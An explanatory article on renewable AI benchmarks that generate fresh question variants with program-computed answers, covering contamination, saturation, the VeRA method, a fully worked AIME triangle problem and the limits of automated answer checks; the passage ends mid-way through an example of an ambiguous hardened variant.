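# Renewable benchmarks: testing AI models on freshly generated variants with program-checked answers

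## Why fixed lists of questions stop measuring

A renewable benchmark is a test for AI models in which a computer program generates new questions and works out the correct answers each time it runs. Researchers build these programs from existing tests so they can compare a model's results on the well-known questions with its results on new ones of the same kind. Most tests are still fixed lists of questions that people wrote once and have reused since, and a fixed list measures less as it gets older.

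### What a benchmark score is

A benchmark is a set of tasks with known answers and a rule for marking them. GSM8K's test set has 1,319 grade-school math word problems. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students, has 30 problems a year, each with a whole-number answer. HumanEval is a set of short programming exercises. Developers quote scores on benchmarks like these when they release a model, and researchers use the scores to rank frontier models, the most capable ones at a given time.

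A script scores a model on a mathematics benchmark by sending it each question with an instruction to put the final answer in an agreed place, usually a box. The script then extracts the answer and compares it with the key. A correct answer can take several forms, such as 1/2 and 0.5. For such cases, *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the methodology page of the model-testing company Artificial Analysis, describes using a second language model to check whether two answers are equal.

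Models also pick their words partly at random, so the same model may get a question right on Monday and wrong on Tuesday. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *VeRA*, which describes a system for turning existing benchmarks into renewable ones, therefore put every question to each model five times and took the mean:

score = 100 × (number of correct answers) / (5 × number of questions)

Avg@5 is a model's average score over five attempts at each problem. One year of AIME has 30 problems, which gives 150 answers per model, so a single answer changes the score by two thirds of a percentage point. Averaging over five attempts reduces the effect of luck in the model's answers, but not the effect of which 30 problems the examiners chose.

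People usually read a score of 84% on AIME as a measure of a model's skill at contest mathematics in general, not just at 30 particular problems. That reading is safe only while the problems are new to the model and hard enough that good models still score differently on them, and neither condition lasts.

### Questions that circulate

Most benchmarks are public, and models learn from enormous amounts of public text, so test questions or their answers can end up in a model's training data. This is called contamination. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists four ways it happens. Web crawlers collect the benchmark's own files. Blog posts and teaching materials repeat the problems in other words. Fine-tuning sets, the smaller collections that developers use to shape a model after its main training, contain questions modelled on benchmarks. Some developers also add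 test questions on purpose. A filter that searches the training data for matching strings of words will miss much of this contamination, because a paraphrase changes a problem's wording but keeps its structure.

The most direct recent evidence comes from *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026), which tested four public base models. These models have been through only the main training and continue whatever text they receive. The researchers gave each model some solved examples and one test question, then let it continue past its answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base went on to write further questions from the same test set, in order, with their answers. It reproduced 96% of HumanEval and 80% of GSM8K, counting only complete matches of question and answer. One of the programs it wrote included a typo from the original ("examble"). DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9%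 of HumanEval and under 1% of GSM8K. Exposure therefore differs a lot between developers, although a low count in this kind of test does not prove that the training data were clean.

To estimate how much the recitable questions added to the scores, Qin and colleagues recomputed each model's average over 20 benchmarks with every recited question marked wrong. ERNIE's average fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first to last among the four models. The drop is an upper limit on what the detected questions added, because a model may well be able to solve a problem it can also recite. On GSM8K, for example, the adjustment leaves ERNIE with 17%, which is not a believable estimate of its grade-school arithmetic.

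In *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) ran a controlled experiment with 2,048 new programming and database tasks. Each task had four options, and the right one depended on a private fact that a model could not work out by reasoning. Singh trained two copies of each model, giving each copy the facts for a different half of the tasks. On the same tasks, the copy that had seen the facts scored 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points higher than the other. The gain was almost the same when he paraphrased the tasks, and it was still 2.8 to 5.6 points when he changed the database layout or programming interface. The copies without the facts could only guess, so these results don't show how much prior exposure would help on a mathematics problem that a model could already half solve.

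Contamination is a property of the training data, which outsiders rarely get to inspect, so "familiarity" is the more useful word for what a tester sees. Familiarity is an advantage on particular questions that comes from earlier exposure to them or their solutions, whether or not the model can recite them.

If every model has read the same test questions, their ranking may still be reliable. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, compared 47 public models on original and paraphrased questions from four benchmarks. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. Paraphrasing does not remove familiarity, so their second check, against newly generated questions, is stronger evidence. The correlation there was still 0.972. So when models have had about equal exposure to the questions,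 their scores rise together and their ranking barely changes. But these models are from the Llama 3 and Qwen1.5 generation, and the spread between ERNIE and DeepSeek suggests that equal exposure can't be assumed in 2026. Whether or not exposure is equal, inflated scores overstate how good each model is.

A fixed list also hides brittleness, which is when a model solves one question but fails another that needs the same computation. A model can be brittle even if it has never seen the questions before. Cheng and colleagues describe a model that solves an AIME problem on a square grid, then treats the grid as square in a new version where it isn't. The model might make this mistake because it is familiar with the original problem, or because it uses a sloppy method that happened to work for the original numbers. The original list can't reveal either weakness because it asks each question with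 only one set of numbers.

### Difficulty that stays put

A fixed list of questions would wear out even if none of them leaked, because models improve and the questions don't get harder. A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so near the top that it no longer separates them. Tests meant to stay hard for years now saturate within months, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Artificial Analysis already lists AIME 2025 and the original Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions built to be hard for AI, as "legacy" evaluations. Cheng and colleagues found that seven of 16 models scored 90% or above on 14 problems from one of the 2024 AIME papers. With five attempts at each problem, the top four models were within 1.4 points of each other, a difference of one answer out of 70.

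Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, tried to measure how common saturation is. They call a benchmark saturated when its top models are statistically indistinguishable and score close to the highest that the benchmark seems to allow. They call it stagnation when the top models have similar scores well below any ceiling, and a better kind of model may end it.

Their index is exp(−R²), where R is the difference between the scores of the best and fifth-best models, divided by the estimated standard error of that difference. The index is near 1 when noise could explain the difference and near 0 when the difference is clearly larger than noise. They calculate the standard error from the square root of the number of questions, instead of the number itself, so that a few very large benchmarks don't dominate the results. For example, suppose the best model scores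 95% on a benchmark of 400 questions and the fifth best scores 92%. Using 20, the square root of 400, gives an index of 0.86, which falls in their "high" band, while using 400 would give 0.05, which they would call low.

Of the 60 text benchmarks in the study, 29 had high or very high saturation. "About half" is a reasonable summary of the field under one defensible setting, but the worked example is a reason to treat that share with caution. When Akhtar and colleagues switched to the full number of questions, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same band, although the order from least to most saturated hardly changed (a rank correlation of 0.92). The index also uses the best observed score as the ceiling, so it cannot by itself distinguish saturation from stagnation.

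The analysis also covered properties that might help a benchmark last longer. Larger test sets distinguished better between models. Older benchmarks were more often saturated (54.5% of those over five years old, against 42.9% of those under two), but that trend on its own was not statistically significant. Benchmarks curated by experts were less saturated than others of similar age. Keeping the test data private made no detectable difference. This result has attracted attention because many people assume that privacy helps, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, which is too few to rule out a benefit.

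Contamination and saturation also make each other worse. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that easy questions spread more widely than hard ones and so leak more, which leaves most of the useful signal in the hardest questions. If so, a long list measures little more than its hardest questions would alone.

Some saturated benchmarks can be fixed without new questions. Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, re-scored eight benchmarks for AI agents and traced much of the bunching in models' scores to pass/fail marking. In one re-run, models that tied on passes differed more than tenfold on a quantity that pass/fail marking left out. Where a task yields a speed or a contest score, finer marking may take less work than writing new questions. An AIME answer is a whole number that is either right or wrong, so AIME needs new questions.

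### Four ways to get new questions

People can write new questions, but checking them is as expensive as writing them. SWE-bench Verified, for example, consists of 500 real software problems. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how the company selected them in 2024 by having three experts independently review each of 1,699 candidates. An audit of 138 problems that one of OpenAI's models often failed still found serious faults in 59.4% of them, which is about one in six of all 500. OpenAI also got three frontier models, its own and two competitors', to reproduce details of the official fixes or problem statements. It stopped reporting scores on the benchmark 18 months after publishing it. Expert work probably produces the best questions, but even these start to lose their value as a test once they are public.

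Testers can instead collect questions from sources newer than the model, as LiveBench does every month. *EnigmaForge* (Eisner, 2026) describes this as giving up permanence for freshness. Someone has to keep collecting questions for as long as the benchmark is in use. June's questions may be easier than March's, so a rise in scores may not mean that the model improved. A question is also fresh only for models that finished training before it appeared.

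Keeping the questions secret stops web crawlers from collecting them and takes little effort at first. But outsiders then cannot look for faulty questions and have to trust whoever holds the answers. Cryptography can ease this problem somewhat. Eisner points to P⁴Bench, which uses zero-knowledge proofs to keep answers private while letting anyone check them. Such proofs show that a statement is true without revealing what makes it true. Secrecy also does not make the questions harder over time.

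A program can also generate new questions. Cheng and colleagues paid about 100 US dollars to have a language model write programs for all 1,319 GSM8K problems, and about 11 dollars for each AIME problem. After that, generating a new question takes one run of a program on an ordinary computer, and no question has to stay secret because any of them can be replaced. The method works only where code can compute the answer, which excludes proofs and most questions of judgement. A developer could also train a model on the generator's output, a weakness Eisner acknowledges in his own benchmark of generated puzzles. Changing the numbers in an old problem replaces a leaked question but leaves it about as easy as before. In the study of 60 benchmarks, the 14 built from templates did not differ significantly in saturation from the other 46. To restore difficulty, the program has to change the computation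 needed to solve the problem.

### From one question to a family

Cheng and colleagues explain the idea with a simple problem. Alice has 5 apples and gives 2 to Bob. How many remain? This is the seed, an existing benchmark question with a known answer, 3. A variant is a new question that needs the same computation but has different numbers, names or wording. For example, Mei has 61 apples and gives 17 to Tom, so 44 remain. The family is all the questions that one program can produce and label. Here the program may pick any two different names and any whole numbers n and k with 0 < k < n < 100, and the answer is always n − k. That allows 4,851 pairs of numbers. With a list of 100 names, the family has about 48 million members.

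A fixed list of questions is one sample from a distribution, and a generator lets anyone draw new samples from it. A tester wants to know p, the model's average accuracy over the whole distribution. The model's accuracy on n randomly drawn questions estimates p with a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). For a model that is right 90% of the time, that is 3 percentage points with 100 questions and 0.3 with 10,000. This estimate assumes that the questions drawn had no influence on the model, which is no longer true once the list is in the training data. Repeating the same questions doesn't fix this, but drawing new ones does, at least as long as nobody has trained on the generator itself. On AIME 2024, all 16 models that Cheng and colleagues tested did worse on a new draw than on the original list.

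The distribution is narrow, though. Thirty seeds give thirty families, and a thousand variants of each will show precisely how a model handles those thirty computations but won't test any others. For example, every question the program writes about apples is a subtraction, no matter how many it writes.

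## Turning one question into a program that writes many

To turn a seed into a family, somebody has to write the question down in a form that a computer can run. Cheng and colleagues call this form a specification. It has three main parts:

- The template, T, is question text with slots for the values that change.
- The generator, G, is a program that picks values for the slots.
- The answer program, V, checks those values and computes the correct answer. (VeRA's first version calls it the verifier.)

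Every new question comes from one draw:

θ = G(s)

x = T(θ)

(b, y) = V(θ)

The generator takes a number s, which fixes its random choices, and returns a set of values θ. In the apple family, θ might be the names Mei and Tom with n = 61 and k = 17. The template turns θ into the question x. The answer program takes the same θ and returns the answer y, which is 44 here, and a flag b, which is true if the values make sense together. The script adds the question to the test only if b is true. With n = 17 and k = 61, for example, Mei would be giving away more apples than she has, so b would be false.

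The answer program calculates from the values alone, without reading the question, so it needs no language model. But this also means that nothing in a draw checks whether the wording matches the calculation. If the question in the template were how many apples Tom gave away, the program would still return 44. The builder has to catch mismatches like this before using the family.

### Getting the same question twice

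A benchmark that changes every time it runs would be hard to check, because a second laboratory could not repeat the first one's test. Computers make random choices by calculation, though, and the same starting number always leads to the same choices. Cheng and colleagues compute that number from three labels:

s = Hash(seed ID, generator ID, sample index)

A hash function turns any input into a number of fixed length. The same input always gives the same number, and a small change in the input gives a completely different one. So the third sample from generator 1 for a particular AIME problem is the same question on every computer that has the specification. The tester gets a new question by raising the sample index. Each question has its own starting number, so adding or removing a question doesn't change the others.

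This also makes the questions predictable. Anyone who has the specification and knows the labels can work out question 1,000 before the tester draws it. For tests that matter, Cheng and colleagues recommend keeping the specifications and random-number keys private and publishing only hashes of the files, so that an auditor can later confirm that nobody changed them. This brings back some of the secrecy that a generator was supposed to make unnecessary, but the tester can still publish all the questions from one round and have new ones for the next.

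### A contest problem worked in full

A subtraction question is too simple to show most of what can go wrong, so a real contest problem is a better example. Problem 10 of the 2024 AIME II concerns a triangle ABC. Its circumcircle, which passes through all three corners, has centre O and radius R = 13. Its incircle, which touches all three sides from the inside, has centre I and radius r = 6. IA is perpendicular to OI. The task is to find AB · AC.

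The two radii fix the distance between the two centres. MathWorld gives the relation as the Euler triangle formula, which in squared form is

OI² = R(R − 2r)

With R = 13 and r = 6, OI² is 13. The triangle AIO has a right angle at I, and its longest side OA is a radius of the circumcircle, so Pythagoras gives

IA² = R² − OI² = R² − R(R − 2r) = 2Rr

which is 156. The solution on the teaching site LIVE by Po-Shen Loh's *2024 AIME II Problem 10* starts with the same two steps.

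The next step is to connect IA with the sides. Let a, b and c be the lengths of BC, AC and AB, so that the answer is bc. One of the ten written solutions on Art of Problem Solving's *2024 AIME II Problems/Problem 10* uses a formula for IA that holds in any triangle:

IA² = bc(b + c − a)/(a + b + c)

The fraction (b + c − a)/(a + b + c) equals 1 − 2a/(a + b + c), so

IA² = bc − 2abc/(a + b + c)

The triangle's area is both abc/(4R) and r(a + b + c)/2. Setting these equal gives abc/(a + b + c) = 2Rr, and therefore

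IA² = bc − 4Rr

There are now two expressions for IA². Putting them together gives bc = 2Rr + 4Rr, or

AB · AC = 6Rr

For the seed this is 6 × 13 × 6 = 468, the official answer. Nothing in the derivation depended on 13 or 6, which is why the problem can become a family. The template has slots for R and r, and the answer program in Cheng and colleagues follows the same route. It computes OI², subtracts that from R² to get IA², and adds 4Rr. Here is what those steps give for five pairs of radii:

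| R | r | OI² | IA² | Computed AB · AC | Valid question? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 6 | 13 | 156 | 468 | Yes (the seed) |
| 14 | 5 | 56 | 140 | 420 | Yes |
| 89 | 22 | 4,005 | 3,916 | 11,748 | Yes |
| 12 | 6 | 0 | 144 | 432 | No |
| 10 | 6 | −20 | 120 | 360 | No |

The last two rows show why the validity flag is needed. With R = 10 and r = 6, the arithmetic gives a plausible 360 without an error, but no triangle has those radii because OI² would be negative. With R = 12 and r = 6, the triangle is equilateral, so O and I are the same point and there is no line OI for IA to be perpendicular to. The answer program must therefore return b = true only when R > 2r.

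That condition is also enough. Solving for the sides of the triangle gives (b − c)² = 8r(R − 2r), which is positive exactly when R > 2r. The seed triangle's sides are about 21.9, 25.4 and 18.4. Checking for exactly R > 2r excludes impossible triangles without rejecting good questions.

A good generator rarely needs the check. If it picked R and r separately from the whole numbers 1 to 100, only 2,450 of the 10,000 pairs would satisfy R > 2r, and the script would throw away about three draws out of four. If it picks r first and then picks R from the numbers above 2r, every draw is valid. Cheng and colleagues call this coherent sampling. It saves almost no time here, because drawing another pair is so fast. It matters more when valid values are rare, as in problems about right triangles with whole-number sides. Two random short sides almost never give a whole number for the third side. A generator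 that picks whole numbers m > n > 0 and uses m² − n² and 2mn as the short sides always does, because the third side is m² + n².

A variant can also move far from its seed. The pair (89, 22) gives an answer of 11,748, which the AIME could not have used because its answers run from 0 to 999. In the first version of their paper, Cheng and colleagues print this variant in Spanish and rename the triangle DEF, but the question still asks for AB · AC. The answer program computed the right number for the radii it received but could not detect that the letters no longer matched.

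### How a model writes the specification

Deriving 6Rr by hand takes a person some time, and a benchmark may have a thousand seeds, so VeRA gives the work to a language model (GPT-5), which Cheng and colleagues call the teacher. The teacher receives a seed with its known answer and returns one structured file containing the template, a list of slots with their allowed ranges, code for the generator and the answer program, and the values that reproduce the seed. For the triangle, those values are R = 13 and r = 6.

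A script then tries to use the file:

1. It reads the file and rejects it if a part is missing.
2. It loads the two programs in a sandbox, a closed environment where the code has no network access and can use only a few basic Python libraries.
3. It runs the answer program on the seed's own values and compares the result with the known answer. This is seed anchoring.
4. It gives the generator and the answer program 300 seconds to produce at least one valid set of values.
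5. It fills in the template, and a language model looks for contradictions or unclear wording in the result.

When a proposal fails, the script sends the teacher the specific error, such as a crash or an answer program that returned 460 for a seed whose answer is 468. The teacher can then repair that part instead of starting again. It gets up to 20 proposals per seed. Once a proposal passes, all later variants of that seed come from running the two programs, without the teacher.

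If all 20 proposals fail, the software restates the seed. It puts a stock phrase such as "Rephrased challenge" in front of the original question, keeps the original answer and marks the result as a fallback. This fills the gap in the list, but the question isn't new, so a model that has memorized the seed's answer can repeat it. Any fallbacks left in a set of variants therefore bring the model's scores on that set closer to its scores on the seeds.

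Cheng and colleagues report these yields, where Beyond-AIME is a set of 100 harder contest-style problems published by ByteDance:

| Benchmark | Seeds | Accepted at first proposal | Accepted within 20 proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (test set) | 1,319 | 1,319 | 1,319 |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 29 | 30 |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 27 | 30 |
| Beyond-AIME | 100 | 63 | 89 |

The full yield on GSM8K is not very surprising, because its problems need only a few steps of arithmetic, which any current model can write as code. The Beyond-AIME row is more informative, because further proposals succeeded on 26 of the 37 seeds that failed at first. The feedback loop, or at least the chance to try again, is therefore useful.

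Some questions must be much harder than others for this teacher to turn into programs. If every proposal had a 63% chance of success whatever the seed, 20 proposals per seed would almost certainly have been enough for all 100, but 11 seeds still failed. The 89 families therefore lean towards problems that reduce to a manageable calculation, and a model's average over them is weaker evidence of how well it handles other problems. GPT-5 dates from 2025, and a stronger teacher would probably convert some of the 11. An accepted specification has passed the script's tests but may still be incorrect.

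### What it costs

Building a specification is expensive compared with using it. If C_synth is the cost of building one, C_sample is the cost of one draw and N is the number of questions drawn, then

cost per question = C_synth/N + C_sample

As N grows, the first term shrinks towards zero, leaving only the cost of a draw. The roughly $100 for GSM8K's 1,319 seeds comes to less than 8 cents per seed. Cheng and colleagues spent about $3,000 on 270 AIME seeds, an average of about $11 each. Two variants from an AIME seed cost about $5.50 apiece, while a thousand cost about a cent apiece. Cheng and colleagues contrast this with the days a professional mathematician typically spends on a single competition problem, although their method still needs somebody to have written the seed.

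An AIME seed cost almost 150 times as much as a GSM8K seed. Retries probably explain little of the difference, because 56 of the 60 seeds from 2024 and 2025 produced a working specification on the first proposal. It seems more likely that the teacher reasoned for much longer about each contest problem.

By the same formula, the method is a poor choice for a tester who needs 30 new questions only once, because they must still produce all 30 specifications. The saving comes from generating more questions from the same families later, when most of the expense is in running the models under test.

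### Templates that people write

People wrote question templates by hand before VeRA, and its three parts are largely a tidier version of what they did. VeRA differs in who does the work, which limits how much of a benchmark the templates can cover.

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) started from individual problems in the GSM8K test set. For each one, an annotator marked the names and numbers that could change, listed the values each could take, and wrote down the conditions that keep the problem sensible. A common condition is divisibility. If children share sweets equally, for example, the number of sweets has to be a multiple of the number of children so that the answer is a whole number. The names of people, foods and currencies came from shared lists. The team checked each template against its original question and then read ten random samples from it.

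They turned 100 questions, 7.6% of the GSM8K test set, into templates and drew 50 new questions from each. They arranged the resulting 5,000 questions as 50 versions of a 100-question test. Reading ten samples per template meant reading 1,000 questions. Doing the same for the full test set would have meant reading over 13,000, in addition to writing the templates.

In *Benchmarking LLMs’ Mathematical Reasoning with Unseen Random Variables Questions*, Hong, Wu and colleagues built a benchmark called RV-Bench from small programs with three modules. One module picks random values, another computes the answer, and the last puts the values into the text and returns the question with its answer. These do the jobs of G, V and T. In the examples they print, the answer module returns no validity flag, so the module that picks the values has to make sure they are valid. In a problem about sharing candies,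 for instance, it first picks a limit per child and then keeps the total within what the children can hold.

Half of RV-Bench comes from MATH, a set of 12,500 high-school competition problems. For the other half, the team rewrote coding tasks from LeetCode, a website for practising programming, as mathematics questions. They describe building 250 of these programs and used 230 in the benchmark (115 from each source), with five questions per program. The 115 from MATH cover less than 1% of that set.

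Handwritten benchmarks can be much larger. Functional MATH also turns MATH problems into programs, and Cheng and colleagues put its coverage at 41.2% of the original. That is a lot to convert by hand, but a score on those problems may not represent the whole benchmark if people converted the easier ones first. VeRA covered all of GSM8K and both years of AIME, so a tester can compare models on the full sets.

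The methods also differ in what changes between questions. RV-Bench keeps the text of a question and changes its values. GSM-Symbolic can change only the names, only the numbers, or both. VeRA can change all of these, as well as the story, the phrasing and the language, as in the Spanish triangle. More variety makes it harder for a model to answer by recognising the text. But if the numbers, the story and the language all change at once and the score falls, the tester can't tell which change was responsible. GSM-Symbolic's narrower changes make the cause easier to identify.

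People who write templates by hand can also judge which numbers are suitable. Mirzadeh and colleagues kept their ranges close to those in GSM8K because they wanted to test reasoning, and large numbers would also have tested arithmetic. Hong and colleagues adjusted both the size of the numbers and the conceptual difficulty of each program by hand, for much the same reason. They did this because variants that share an answer program can still differ in difficulty.

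### What "the same computation" means

Cheng and colleagues call two questions equivalent if they have the same solution program and differ only in the values that go into it. In symbols, take a question x = T(θ) and another question x′ = T′(θ′), where the templates T and T′ may use different words. They need the same computation if a single answer program V accepts both sets of values and gives both correct answers:

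V(θ) = (true, y) and V(θ′) = (true, y′)

A paraphrase is the special case in which θ′ = θ. The wording changes, but the values and therefore the answer stay the same. A model that has memorised "468" still gets a paraphrase of the triangle problem right, but it has to find a new answer, 420, for the variant with R = 14 and r = 5.

Taken literally, the definition is too broad. Someone could write one program that subtracts apples when the first slot is 1 and solves triangles when it is 2, and both problems would count as the same computation. The definition is useful only if V applies a single method to all its inputs, but it has no formal rule requiring this. 6Rr fairly clearly meets this condition. In a long program full of special cases, though, two sets of values may follow quite different paths through the code, and whether they still need the same computation becomes a matter of judgement.

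The definition also refers to the program's method, but a model may use a different one. Some of the solutions on Art of Problem Solving derive the general formula 6Rr, while others substitute 13 and 6 early. Both approaches solve the seed correctly, but someone who has the formula can answer every variant with one multiplication, while someone who worked with the numbers has to redo the whole calculation.

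Most importantly, the definition does not promise equal difficulty. The triangle family happens to be quite even, since new radii change little except the size of the final multiplication. Other families are not. One AIME problem, the source of the square-grid example, asks for the number of ways to place white and black chips in a 5 × 5 grid. All chips in a row or column must have the same colour, and there must be no room for another chip. With enough chips of both colours, the count for m rows and n columns is

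(2^m − 2)(2^n − 2) + 2

The first two factors count the ways to assign colours to the rows and columns when both colours appear among the rows and both among the columns, with a chip wherever a row and a column agree. The final 2 counts the grids filled with a single colour. For the seed this gives 30 × 30 + 2 = 902. One of VeRA's variants has a 1 × 2 grid, and the same formula gives 0 × 2 + 2 = 2. The same program solves both problems, but a person can solve the variant without that computation by trying arrangements, which would be impractical for the seed's 902.

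A variant can also be harder than its seed. Another AIME problem colours each corner of a regular octagon red or blue at random and asks for the probability that some rotation moves every blue corner to a place that was red. Cheng and colleagues made a variant with 12 corners. Someone who solves the problem by counting blue corners has to consider up to four in the seed and up to six in the variant, with many more arrangements to check. A program can run through all the colourings of either shape instantly, so the change adds much more work for the person or model solving the problem than for the answer program.

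Even the form of the answer can affect the solver's work. In one RV-Bench problem, a right triangle has short sides of 10 and 24, so its long side is 26 and the answer is 5/13. Hong and colleagues let the short sides vary from 5 to 30, and one variant has sides of 16 and 10. Its long side is the square root of 356, and the answer has to be rounded to 0.85. The method is the same, but the solver no longer gets a neat fraction as a hint that the solution is on track.

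VeRA can optionally limit how far a variant moves from its seed. It measures this distance by combining the relative change in the numbers with the amount of text that differs, and the script accepts only variants within a set limit. This keeps out extreme values, but distance from the seed is a weak guide to difficulty. For example, going from 8 corners to 12 increases the number in the question by half but raises the number of possible colourings from 256 to 4,096.

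## How the answers are checked, and which errors get through

A specification that runs without errors can still give wrong answers. Cheng and colleagues write in VeRA's conference abstract that after validation "correctness amortizes across an unbounded stream" of new questions. Mistakes carry over in the same way, so if the answer program contains a wrong formula, a thousand draws can give a thousand wrong answers, and a model that solves those questions correctly is marked wrong.

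### What "certified" means

Cheng and colleagues call their answers certified, meaning that a program computed each one after passing certain checks. They have not formally proved that the program answers the question in the template. Such a proof would need the question in a formal language, and a person would still have to decide whether the formal version means the same as the English one.

VeRA has six layers of checks. Seed anchoring applies to variants that keep the seed's computation, and noise discrimination applies to hardened variants, which change the computation to make the question harder.

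| Check | An error it catches | An error it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Execution | A program that crashes | A program that runs and returns the wrong number |
| Valid sampling | A generator that finds no valid values in 300 seconds | A condition that nobody wrote into the answer program |
| Reading check by a language model | Contradictory or unclear wording | Clear wording that doesn't match the program |
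| Seed anchoring | A program that doesn't return 468 for the triangle seed | A wrong formula that happens to return 468 |
| Noise discrimination | An answer that a language model can tell is wrong | A mistake that the language model shares |
| Expert audit | Any of these, in the questions the experts read | Errors in questions that nobody reads |

Checking only that a program runs is the weakest check. *RePro* (2026), which presents a proof-based method for rewriting benchmarks, examined the failures of VarBench, an earlier generator. Some of VarBench's programs didn't run, others ran but returned wrong answers, and some of its questions broke a condition that the original problem had left unstated.

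The AIME problem about black and white chips shows how an unstated condition can matter. It supplies 25 chips of each colour for 25 cells, so the chips never run out, and the formula for the answer ignores the supply. For a 2 × 2 grid, the formula gives 6 placements, two of which fill the grid with four chips of a single colour, one for each colour. If a variant supplies four red chips and three purple ones, the all-purple grid is impossible. The answer is then 5, or 9 if a grid with three purple chips counts as full because no purple chips are left to add. A program that never compares the number of chips with the number of cells would still return 6, although it would return the correct 902 for the seed problem.

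The reading check rejected 3.1% of the finished questions, for example because their conditions contradicted each other. But a clear question can still fail to match its program. In *Scaling the Scaling Logic* (2026), reviewers examined 100 families of program-generated logic puzzles, each with three programs for checking answers, and found 85 families usable. In five of the other 15, all three programs agreed with each other but contradicted the question. For instance, the text might describe swaps in both directions, while the programs allowed them in only one. Extra programs catch coding mistakes but miss a misreading of the question that they all share.

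Experts who reviewed generated school mathematics exercises for *VeriMath* (2026) also flagged invalid problem statements more often than wrong answers. The sample was small, with only two wrong answers, but the result fits the same pattern of computers being better at calculating answers than at detecting questions that make no sense.

### What the seed's answer can't show

Seed anchoring compares the program with an answer that people have already checked, which makes it the most useful automatic test for equivalent variants. It tests the program at only one point, though. The correct formula for the triangle family is 6Rr, where R and r are the radii of the two circles. Two wrong formulas also pass:

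| Formula in the program | Seed (R = 13, r = 6) | R = 20, r = 6 | R = 14, r = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6Rr (correct) | 468 | 720 | 420 |
| 36R | 468 | 720 | 504 |
| 2Rr + 24R | 468 | 720 | 476 |

The program with 36R hard-codes the seed's r = 6. The last formula is a more believable mistake, where the programmer adds 4Rr as the final step but leaves the seed's 6 in place of r. Both programs give the right answer for every triangle with r = 6 and no others.

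Anchoring also doesn't test whether the program rejects impossible values. The seed satisfies R > 2r, so a program that doesn't check this condition still passes, and it would then give answers for impossible triangles, such as one with R = 10 and r = 6. A good generator would never pick those values, but then only the generator is preventing the error.

Labelling errors can cause a drop from seeds to variants even when the variants come from programs that passed anchoring. For the triangle with radii 14 and 5, a program that calculates the answer as 36R would mark the correct answer, 420, wrong, so even a model that makes no mistakes would score lower on the variants. Cheng and colleagues therefore overstated their case when they argued, in the first version of their paper, that labelling errors cannot explain the drop because every program passed anchoring.

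Checking each answer by a different method would expose both wrong formulas. In the triangle problem, a triangle with sides of about 21.4, 27.8 and 15.1 has radii 14 and 5 and meets the right-angle condition, and the product of its last two sides is 420. For the 12-corner variant of the octagon problem, a direct count shows that 1,094 of the 4,096 ways to colour the corners allow a suitable rotation. The probability is therefore 547/2048 and the requested sum is 2,595, which matches the answer Cheng and colleagues print.

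Testers can also test the checking programs themselves. In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) study programs that judge the work of AI agents. They also use the word "certified", but for tasks whose official checking program has passed a series of tests. In one test, they delete part of the program and see whether the verdict changes for any of their sample solutions. If it doesn't, the samples were too weak to test that part. By this standard, the seed alone is too weak for the triangle family, because deleting the R > 2r condition changes nothing at R = 13 and r = 6.

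### Harder questions have no known answer

A hardened variant needs a new answer program, and there is no official answer to check the program's output against. According to Cheng and colleagues, the program can omit a condition stated in the question, solve for the wrong quantity, or contain an algebra mistake.

Cheng and colleagues therefore use an answer judge, a language model that receives a question and a proposed answer and decides whether the answer is correct. The judge gives five verdicts on each hardened variant, two on the program's own answer and three on altered versions of it, in random order. In their printed code, an altered whole number differs from the original by 1 to 9. The judge is expected to accept the program's answer and reject the altered ones, and the variant passes if at least four verdicts are as expected.

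The altered answers are meant to catch a careless judge. A judge that accepts every answer gets two verdicts right, and one that rejects every answer gets three, so neither passes any variants. A judge that decides by coin toss still passes 6 in 32 variants on average, or about 19%.

A wrong answer can pass fairly easily with a threshold of four. If the judge rejects all three altered answers, the program's answer passes as long as the judge accepts it at least once in two tries. A particular wrong answer that the judge accepts 10% of the time would then have a 19% chance of passing (1 − 0.9²), compared with 1% under a threshold of five. But the stricter threshold would also discard many good questions. If the judge accepts a correct answer only 60% of the time, the variant passes 84% of the time with a threshold of four and 36% with five.

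Cheng and colleagues set the threshold at four using 50 AIME variants, which doctoral students in science and engineering checked independently. At four, the judge accepted one wrong item and rejected three correct ones. At five, it accepted no wrong items but rejected 14 correct ones.

One error in a sample of 50 is compatible with a true error rate of about one in ten. The sample also includes items whose answers were correct, so the judge may have missed a much larger share of the wrong ones. If only two answers were wrong, for example, it missed half of them.

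The judge isn't very independent either. GPT-5 both wrote and judged the specifications, so it may have repeated its own mistakes. The judge also saw the seed's solution and was told that it would see the teacher's reasoning, which might contain errors. This help makes it easier for the judge to confirm a correct answer to a question it couldn't solve alone, but it may also lead the judge to make the same errors.

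The code also has a small fault. It never lowers an answer below zero, so when the correct answer is 0, about half of the "altered" answers are also 0. A perfect judge would accept these, but the script would count each acceptance as a mistake and fail the variant. If Cheng and colleagues ran the code as printed, the effect on their results was probably tiny, because few contest problems have the answer 0.

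A more serious weakness is that the altered answers are all close to the program's answer, so they test whether the judge can calculate more than whether it understands the question as a reader would. In the first version of the paper, one hardened variant of the triangle problem replaces the right angle between IA and OI with a 60° angle. It has R = 15 and r = 5, and the printed answer is 600.

The cosine rule for triangle AIO gives

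R² = IA² + OI² − 2 · IA · OI · cos(∠AIO)

Here R² is 225 and OI² = R(R − 2r) is 75. If angle AIO is 60°, IA² is 300, and adding 4Rr, which is also 300, gives AB · AC = 600. But lines that cross at 60° also form a 120° angle. If angle AIO is 120°, IA² is 75 and AB · AC is 375. Both triangles exist. The first has sides of about 16.6, 29.2 and 20.5, and the second has sides of about 28.3, 29.9 and 12.6.

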